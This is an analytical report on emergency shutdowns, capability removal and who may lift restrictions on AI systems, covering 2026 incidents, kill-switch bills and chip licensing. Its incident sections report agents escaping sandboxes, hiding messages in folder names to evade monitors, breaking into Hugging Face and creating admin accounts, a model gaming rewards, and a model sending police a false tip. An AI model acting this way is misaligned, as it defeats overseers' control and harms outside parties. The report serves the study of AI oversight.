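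The newest version, from July 2026, is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module for each sensitive subject, so that a developer can switch each subject on or off independently. One 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. These four modules give 16 possible configurations from one training run, whereas filtering the training data would require a separate run for each.

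Roland and colleagues measured what a model knew by asking how far through its training an ordinary model had reached the same level. A score of 1 means that the removal had no effect. Even a model that never saw a topic scores well above 0, because general language skills help with every topic. In a test on children's stories, the removed topics scored as follows:

| Method | Right after removal | After further training on the topic |
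|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, module deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Unlearning lost nearly all its effect, while deleting a module held up as well as filtering. When half of the training data for the 800-million-parameter model had no labels, GRAM did much better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on removed subjects compared with filtering's 0.85 (lower is better). GRAM also closely matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the difference in knowledge between a model with a module and the same model without it grew with size. Roland and colleagues caution that this difference is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, a large model with the module removed still has more knowledge of the topic than a small one.

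GRAM's most useful feature for emergency controls is that a module can be switched off without being deleted. Switching it off is reversible. When the researchers gradually raised a module's influence from zero to one, its knowledge returned in full without affecting the rest of the model. A developer could turn this into a latched restriction by moving the module's weights to a separate store and giving the key to whoever may approve a reset. Deleting every copy of the module would make the removal last about as long as filtering does and leave the developer with the rest of the model.

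Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows how well the modules would work when a developer trains the model to follow instructions, as every commercial developer does. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too mixed with useful knowledge for any method to separate.

In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, readers considered whether removing a capability would still help with more capable future models that keep learning after deployment and can work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that the models would at least have to use computing power to do so. That would slow a model down but not stop it, and the developer would have to keep testing for the capability after removing it.

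### Capabilities behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, such a model behaves like a weaker one. The researchers built these models to find out whether testers could uncover a model's hidden abilities, and did not propose the models as a safeguard.

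A password lock is reversible by design, since anyone with the password can lift it for a single request. It also gives the model a hidden mode. Suppose the accounts agent's supplier had locked its model's ability to write software exploits this way. The lock would protect the company from ordinary users, but the supplier and anyone who stole the password could still use the ability, which the company didn't know it had installed.

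Further training often exposed the locked capability. A few good worked examples were frequently enough, even when they came from only one area of what the password had hidden. Without good examples, rewarding the model for better answers often worked too, though less reliably. A password lock is therefore much easier to uncover than the undetectable backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues described, but only for a tester who can retrain the model and thinks to look for the right capability.

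### What a failed recovery can prove

A relearning test that quickly restores a capability shows that the removal was weak, but a test that doesn't restore it shows only that one particular attempt failed. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that a low score, either right after unlearning or after a short relearning test, may mean that the model is suppressing the knowledge.

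The amount of retraining text strongly affects how much of a removed capability returns. In their tests on scientific text, Roland and colleagues gave the model about half a million tokens on each removed subject, and they expect that far more text would partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much. Neither test rules out a better method that needs less text. Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of retraining and consider attacks that take fewer resources plausible.

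Test scores can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the questions right on a widely used biology test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In several of the other experiments, researchers measured only how well a model predicts text about a subject, which is a rough guide to whether it could help someone do harm.

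For practical reasons, these experiments mostly removed harmless subjects, such as Korean, medicine or children's stories about aliens, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. Unlike a body of facts, a capability such as breaking into networks combines programming, planning and persistence, all of which a useful agent needs. None of these experiments removed such a skill from an agent and then checked whether it was gone.

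### Deleting the weights

Deleting all of a model's weights removes the need to test what the model still knows, but any surviving copy keeps the capability. Every method that alters an existing model has the same limitation, because earlier copies remain unchanged. A developer that has promised to preserve its models' weights will have kept such a copy on purpose.

Some of a deleted model's capabilities may also survive in other models. If a customer has distilled it, the student model will still behave much like the original. Other developers may also soon have something similar. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that openly published models usually trail the best private ones by six to twelve months, so deleting a leading model may keep its capabilities out of public reach for less than a year.

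### Which removals are fast enough

The table lists the methods roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Method | Time needed once an emergency begins | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Password lock | A short training run, plus testing | The password, or a few good examples |
| Refusal training | A short training run, plus testing | Clever wording, or brief further training |
| Unlearning | A short training run, plus testing | Brief further training, sometimes on unrelated text |
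| Switching off a module | Almost none, if the model already has one | Switching it back on |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Up to 60–80% of a full training run | At best, as much further training as after filtering |
| Filtering the training data | A full training run | Longer training on the missing material, for under $100 in the models tested |
| Deleting a module | Almost none, if the model already has one and the developer can find every copy | About as much further training as after filtering |
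| Deleting all the weights | As long as it takes to find every copy | A new training run, or a forgotten copy |

Filtering training data is too slow for a first response because the developer then has to train the whole model again. The filtering step in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment took only about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computing that training required. Refusal training and unlearning are fast enough for a first response, but they are the least durable methods.

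A developer facing an alarm should therefore first cut the model's permissions or take it offline, then modify the weights while that restriction is in place. Unlearning can still be useful at that stage as an extra safeguard for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, where outsiders can't retrain it. The developer would need to repeat its relearning tests after every update.

Deleting a module is the only method in the table that is fast, durable and leaves most of the model intact, but it only works for capabilities the developer chose to isolate before training. If the developer created modules only for virology and nuclear physics, there is no module to remove in an emergency involving fraud.

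## Restrictions imposed on deployed AI systems and how they were lifted

In three emergencies in 2026, AI developers responded first by cutting off users, closing network connections or locking a model away. These steps were quick, but someone then had to decide when to lift each restriction. In one case the developer restarted its tests too early, and its agents reached the public internet within about a day.

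### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general release, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the emergency to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

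On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no details of the security concern and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had withdrawn that access without any such threat. A source familiar with the administration's side said that Anthropic had at first refused to act on Amazon's findings.

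Anthropic had never built a way to limit access to verified US nationals, so it used the next stricter option it had, which was to switch both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available as a fallback.

Only the government could lift the order, so the restriction was latched for Anthropic. On June 26 the government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos had fewer safeguards but came back first, probably because Anthropic already knew who its users were.

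Anthropic has published two kinds of evidence for lifting the order. First, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable, and all eight of the other models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code, which suggests that the alarm was false. Second, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after this change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both versions extremely strong.

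If the alarm was false, the government could have lifted the order without any repair to Fable. If Fable really was dangerous, its return was only as safe as the new classifier, and the 99% figure covers only one technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. These promises may have helped end the dispute, but they are not evidence that Fable had become safer. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), published in Fortune, described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

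The repair, a new classifier, also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and an older model answered them instead. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Anthropic then loosened these safeguards in stages. It said in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, that it would let all users search source code for flaws. This made much of what Amazon's technique had unlocked in June openly available less than three months later. Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

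Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over such narrow bypasses, no leading developer could release a new one. It supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law, which is what bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act try to create. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. The scale has four criteria:

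- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons are right. The draft would help a developer decide how urgently to impose a restriction, but it contains no test for when to lift one.

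### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI stopped the same kind of test twice in July 2026, and testing resumed too soon after the first stop. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet, and downloaded software packages through a program called Artifactory.

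OpenAI describes several early signs of trouble in its technical report on the incident. In May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the run could continue.

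On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made it unavailable. Staff investigated on July 5, found the agents' unauthorized account, took the program offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a new copy with the known flaws blocked and resumed the cyber tests on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached an outside website.

Restarting the tests must have looked reasonable. Staff had found and closed a flaw, and on July 6 three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory had failed. But the agents soon exploited other flaws in Artifactory, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were cooperating. Once the tests resumed, agents set up a new message board by hiding notes in folder names. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of this activity while agents could use the first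 message board. Rebuilding Artifactory could not change what that model had learned, just as restoring an agent's instructions does not clear its memory.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI received the alert that led to the second stop at 12:03 UTC on July 19, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took full control of an underlying machine, and created a new administrator account.

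OpenAI then tightened the restriction over ten days:

| Date | Containment step |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Stopped active ExploitGym runs and began disabling the test |
| July 20 | Blocked all new runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, and cut outbound network access |
| By July 23 | Reported all work with the research model's family shut down and locked the weights |
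| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Found and shut down one more saved version from the same family |

The last version turned up six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down, although every copy was on OpenAI's own systems. Stopping one family would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential for itself. Revoking only the existing credentials would have left this route open.

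OpenAI itself decides when to lift these restrictions. It approves each use separately and sets conditions on the test environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not let even lower-risk cyber tests resume automatically. It has given no date for the return of ExploitGym or the research model, and has not yet named the person or team who can approve their return.

Under a new target, OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone meets both targets, an hour could pass between detection and the decision to pause, so the new target is not a maximum shutdown time. OpenAI is also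 building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, but has said only that the wait will be short.

The new rule's main improvement is that staff must pause the test by default unless they can dismiss the alert as false. On June 27 the staff had correctly traced the alert to the agents, so this rule would have required them to pause the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

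The second stop affected OpenAI's researchers but not its customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the break-in, stayed on sale. The version on sale had the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI acknowledged in July that the stricter controls were slowing its researchers' work.

### Anthropic's tests and the live internet, July to October 2026

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified the three incidents that it disclosed on July 30.

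The internal tests were running again by the end of August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the changes Anthropic made before restarting them. The company moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and searched transcripts of recent tests for other escapes. It also built a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or leave the test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers could resume after Anthropic asked them to adopt a set of safety practices.

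For several weeks, Anthropic also paused riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practices on. It restarted most of them with a similar classifier but kept the most difficult cases paused until a person had reviewed each one.

In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations, having already done so for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of these actions, including Claude Mythos Preview exploiting a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation and Claude Haiku 4.5 sending Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic announced no change to web access for customers.

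The cutoff is reversible, and Anthropic can lift it without anyone else's approval. It has set no end date and will keep the restriction until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behavior. In tests, the new measures blocked all the reported cases. That is encouraging, but OpenAI's first restart also followed repairs to known flaws, and its agents found new ones.

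A period with no reported incidents would not be strong evidence either. Haiku sent the false tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later. Someone reviewing that period before the discovery could have concluded that nothing had happened. A trial period before a reset needs to be longer than incidents usually take to discover.

Anthropic recommends that outside evaluators run a more demanding test before an evaluation. They tell the model to try to escape from its sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Like Sendmail's attempt to regain root privileges, this tests the restriction by attempting the forbidden action. The test could still miss an escape that the model finds only after thousands of runs, so Anthropic advises testing at length.

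Human reviewers can also undermine a good monitor. In April, before any of these incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and returned those to use only after repairs. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. This resembles wrongly lifting a restriction, which has probability q in the decision rule, but Anthropic has not published how often its reviewers made this mistake.

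The October cutoff leaves Anthropic with fewer chances to observe how Claude behaves on real websites, because the company dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline, though its customers can still send Claude to those sites. Some of the tests can run on offline copies of websites, but a model may behave differently if it detects that a site is a copy.

### Pressure to restore: Bing and GPT-4o

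Microsoft relaxed an earlier restriction in small steps. In February 2023, its new Bing chatbot became hostile or declared its love during some long conversations. Microsoft said that very long chats could confuse the model, and on February 17 it limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 per day. Many users asked for longer chats. On February 21, Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60, and it raised them further over the following months.

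Only Microsoft could change the limits on conversation length. The limits cut off long conversations, both useful and disturbing, but left short ones intact. By raising the limit one exchange at a time, the company could check whether the fault returned and lower the limit again if it did. This approach suits a fault that gets worse as a chat gets longer, but it would be less useful for an agent that can do serious damage with its first action.

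OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was a product decision, so it is evidence only of the pressure to restore a popular system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

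OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o over a danger, so its return after user protests did not depend on new safety evidence. A developer that withdraws a popular model in an emergency should expect similar protests, and would need a safety reason strong enough to justify keeping the model withdrawn despite them. It also follows from the argument for commitment that users have less reason to prepare a fallback if they expect the developer to restore the model under pressure.

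### Keeping retired models

Anthropic retires a model when a newer one arrives, which ends normal access to the old model. Retirement stays reversible because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models. It can restore access later without anyone else's permission.

Besides the misbehavior of models facing replacement, Anthropic gave three reasons in 2025 for its promise to preserve old models. Some users valued particular models, researchers could still learn from old ones, and the models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The last reason is the most uncertain, but the promise doesn't depend on it. Users and researchers benefit only if Anthropic gives them access, which costs more than storage. The preserved copies also need to be protected from theft for as long as they exist.

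Saved copies can also help during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company went back to a version saved before the behavior appeared, discarded three days of training, and corrected the training environments. Without that copy, it would have had to train the behavior out of the model or restart from an even older version.

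### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the developer restricted | Who could lift it | Time in force | Basis for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All access | US government | 19 days for Fable, 14 for the first Mythos users | New classifier, government tests and promises |
| OpenAI's cyber tests, first stop | Test runs and Artifactory | OpenAI | About two days | Repair of known flaws |
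| OpenAI's cyber tests, second stop | ExploitGym, network access and a research model | OpenAI | No end date | Separate review of each use |
| Anthropic's cyber tests | Test runs | Anthropic | Less than six weeks | New monitor and stronger sandboxes |
| Anthropic's internal evaluations | Live internet access | Anthropic | No end date | Confirmation that safeguards work reliably |
| Bing chat | Length and number of chats | Microsoft | Eased from the fourth day | User requests and gradual trial |
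| GPT-4o | Access in ChatGPT | OpenAI | A few days | User protest |
| Retired Claude models | Normal access | Anthropic | Indefinite | Anthropic's choice |

In seven of the eight rows, the company that would benefit from restoring the system also decided whether to restore it. The exception was the export order, where the government made that decision. This protected the decision from Anthropic's commercial interests, but the government did not at first tell Anthropic what it needed to fix. An outside authority works better if it states the conditions for lifting a restriction when imposing it.

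None of the developers destroyed a model's weights. OpenAI came closest, but only moved the research model to restricted storage and began changing the keys. Keeping the weights fits the economic argument for keeping a choice open during an investigation, though the companies also had commercial and scientific reasons to do so.

OpenAI's July restart shows that repairing the flaw that caused an alarm does not always make it safe for a developer to resume. The export order shows that a restriction can be broader in practice than its wording. Both cases are well documented, but they do not establish how often such problems occur.

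The known cases are also an unusual selection. They became public because they affected many users or outside organizations, or because a company chose to disclose them. The public may never learn about a restriction that worked on an internal model, or about a bad restart that nobody noticed. Most of the details come from the companies involved, which have reason to present their decisions favorably. No one can observe what would have happened without a restriction. If nobody misused Fable after its return, the new classifier may have worked, or the model may never have been more dangerous than its competitors.

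These cases are also too few to estimate q. Apart from the GPT-4o decision, developers or the government fully or partly lifted four of the restrictions: the export order, OpenAI's first stop, Anthropic's pause on cyber tests and the Bing limits. One of those four decisions is known to have failed. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.6% to 81%. In the earlier example, deleting the model became the better choice once q passed 18%, which is well within that range. The estimate of q itself would be even weaker, because q counts only systems that really were dangerous, and nobody knows how many of these four were.

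## Laws and chip designs that settle who may lift a restriction

A law or a chip's design can settle in advance who may lift an emergency restriction. Either can also determine what happens if nobody acts, which matters because the responsible official may be slow, absent or unwilling to decide. The main American bill has detailed rules for imposing a restriction but almost none for ending one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

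Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require these companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down.

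The bill also sets out a graduated set of responses. A company could slow a model or give it less computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. But the department only has to consider requiring these responses. If it decided not to require them, companies would need only the four cruder abilities.

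An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The secretary of homeland security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and orders a proportionate response.
2. The company carries out the order itself. The department gets no direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.
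3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users where it can and confirms that it has complied. The department then checks.
4. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the secretary to reconsider. Asking does not suspend the order.
5. The secretary has five days to answer. No answer counts as a refusal.
6. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

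The duty to preserve the weights keeps the restriction reversible, and the operating records give investigators evidence to examine. For the company, the order is latched, because it stays in force until someone else lifts it. The control isn't one-way for the secretary, who both imposes the order and rules on the petition. Only the court is independent, and the text doesn't specify whether it may suspend the order while it considers the case.

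Both routes suit an order that was wrong from the start better than one that is no longer necessary. Suppose a company repairs the fault in its model on day 20. The deadline for a petition passed 18 days earlier. The company can still go to court, but courts usually judge an agency's order on the evidence the agency had at the time, so the repair may not count. After day 60, both routes are closed. The secretary could presumably withdraw the order, but the text contains no duty to review it, no test for lifting it and no expiry date. The secretary must report to Congress, but the report need only cover the reason for the order, the actions ordered and the company's name.

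An automatic expiry date would solve this, but an order against a truly dangerous model could lapse while officials were busy with the emergency. Congress could instead keep the order in force by default and require the secretary to review it every 30 days against conditions stated when it was issued.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests that those conditions might depend on whether an AI system is deliberately working against its operators. In an accident, such as several AI systems driving each other into a spiral, the danger ends once someone breaks the connection between them, so automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly are enough. A system that deliberately works against its operators may have left dormant copies elsewhere or may start up again when the restriction ends. Officials should then keep the restriction until they have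 removed the threat, since lifting it earlier would bring the danger back. The framework doesn't cover detection and verification, so officials would still have to work out which kind of incident they faced.

Because the company operates the switch, only the law stops it from restarting the model. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and the attorney general could also ask a court to intervene. A company that only just meets the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it could not afford to disobey for long. But if a company earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model, or over $20 million a day, a full shutdown would cost it more in lost revenue than the largest possible fine.

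### Which emergencies the bill would reach

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill's definitions fit neither case well. A covered incident means that

- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down,
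- the system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or did $100 million of economic damage,
- the system concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

All of these must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would say that ExploitGym fits that term.

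In June, people prompted Fable past its safeguards, and it did what they asked. Nobody reported deaths or damage on the required scale. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill, a credible risk is enough to use the graduated ladder, which the department need not adopt, but the secretary can use the emergency power only after an incident has occurred.

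The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so it might be able to bring unreleased models within the law. The bill does not require it to update the definition of an incident, so changing the exclusion for testing would probably require an amendment. California is meanwhile using the courts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit that the state filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

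In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A switch that stays with the company

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Republican Senator John Kennedy, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build a kill switch into it. The companies would be responsible for using the switch, Anews reported. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a bill of the same name in the House, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

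If the company decides when to impose a restriction, it presumably also decides when to lift it. It knows its own system best and can act within minutes, but it loses money while the model is off, so it may lift the restriction too early. A government that loses nothing by waiting may lift it too late. Congress could combine company and government control by letting companies impose and lift their own restrictions, except where a government order is in force.

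Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He said an open-ended mandate might reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into programs that analyze prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy rejected this as another delay. According to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*, Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

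The thresholds in H.R. 9917 address part of Paul's objection, since few if any doctors earn $500 million a year from an AI model. The rest of the objection still applies, because a prescription program stops working if the government shuts down the model it runs on, even though the program's maker has no duties under the law.

The study that California's governor ordered in September is closer to Paul's approach.

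### Services that stop along with the model

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that so many businesses have built AI into their work that a shutdown could disrupt them overnight. He worried most that officials would use a shutdown switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that smaller companies would suffer more because they are more likely to depend on a single leading model.

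Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and more likely to misuse it. His concern about speed is reasonable. In July, OpenAI's own staff took more than five hours after the alert to begin stopping their agents, and a secretary who first had to establish the facts and consult two other officials would probably have taken longer. Thierer also expects companies to meet only the government's minimum, which would create a "false baseline of safety".

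The bill's sponsors address the fear of disruption with a graduated response, in which officials would slow a system before shutting it down. The bill also directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that companies able to stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. Barlet partly agrees, since he expects clear safety requirements to make organizations more willing to invest in AI.

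The most useful of these answers is to move to a backup, provided that the backup is safe. In evidence to the British Parliament, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in AI development, criticized the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for requiring neither a way to disable AI systems in critical infrastructure nor a backup for them. It argued that without a backup, an operator has a reason to keep a compromised system running, because disabling it would cut off the service. An official deciding whether to sign an order under H.R. 9917 would face the same pressure, because that bill makes the backup optional. H.R. 9917 would also leave the AI company to provide the backup, although a hospital or power company knows much better what its own work requires.

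### Stopping and recalling under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both stop buttons and official withdrawals. Under Article 14, the person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This wording leaves the designer to decide what counts as safe, as the standard for factory machines does. Article 14 does not specify who may restart the system.

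If a high-risk system is dangerous and its provider doesn't correct it, a national authority can restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Other countries' authorities and the European Commission normally have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure legally counts as justified, so here too the restriction stays by default. If somebody objects, the Commission reviews the measure, and the country must withdraw it if the Commission finds it unjustified. The Commission can therefore end a restriction it didn't impose, without the provider having to go to court.

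Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. So a provider can learn what it must do before it loses access to the market, which Anthropic could not do in June.

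### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

Petrie proposed licensed chips. An authority can restrict such a chip by letting its license expire, and lift the restriction by issuing a new license.

The length of the licenses determines how quickly chips stop once the authority stops issuing new ones. Suppose licenses last a week and their expiry dates are spread evenly. If the authority stops issuing them on Monday morning, half the chips will still be running on Thursday evening, and the last will stop the following Monday morning. With one-hour licenses, every chip would stop within an hour, but a one-hour computer failure at a licensor would also stop every chip that depends on it. The license length is both the longest wait for a restriction to take full effect and the longest licensor failure through which any chip can keep running. A license long enough to be reliable is therefore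 too slow for an emergency in which agents do serious damage within hours, and the operator would need a faster control as well.

A licensor can also be taken over by someone who would misuse it, or abuse its position itself. In *Part III* of a series on chips that enforce rules about their own use, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that a government issuing a separate license for each device would gain considerable power over individual users. They describe two ways to limit that power. The first is to accept a license from any one of several major states, so that a chip stops only if all of them refuse. However, a single friendly government can then keep a dangerous data center running. The second replaces the license with a location check, which locks a chip unless it can verify that it is close enough to an authorized server. Whoever owns the servers can decide where chips may run, but cannot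 block one user's chips while allowing another's in the same place.

### Who may change the rules on a chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees go further than licenses. A protected processor on each chip checks the chip's work against a set of rules, which might, for example, forbid training a model above a certain size unless it passes safety tests. Aarne and Petrie's basic version has a small group of "approvers", probably major states or groups of states, whose signatures the chip recognizes:

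| Decision | Signatures needed | If the signatures are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | All approvers | The current rules stay until they expire, perhaps after three months |
| Extend the current rules | Some fraction, such as a majority | The chips lock when the rules expire |

Requiring every signature for a change protects each state from rules aimed at it. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether the chips guard against it. The rules expire so that owners have to install new ones, and the extension prevents a single approver from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

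This design makes a poor emergency control. Suppose three states must all approve new rules, and two of them learn that a certain kind of training is dangerous. They can't forbid it, because the third won't sign. They can refuse to extend the current rules, but then every chip locks when those rules expire, including chips doing harmless work. Locking every chip therefore requires fewer states than banning only the dangerous training, and it may take three months to take effect. The two states could also threaten a lockout to extract unrelated concessions from the third.

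Letting any single approver extend the rules would remove that threat, but one approver could then agree to stricter rules with the other two while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for its own data centers. Chips could report which rules they are running and block a return to an earlier version, although a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a protected processor that will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

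If every approver had to sign a repair, a government that found a way around the rules on its own chips could block the repair and remain the only one free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make such an agreement unacceptable to important states.

States could vote on changes instead of requiring everyone's consent. If a change needs k of n votes, a state can block it alone only if it holds at least n − k + 1 of them. Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one vote too few. If a change needs six of nine votes, for example, blocking it takes four. Voting would let most states impose an urgent restriction over one state's objection. It would also let them slow down a type of chip used mainly by a rival, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to block any change, which would largely bring back the veto.

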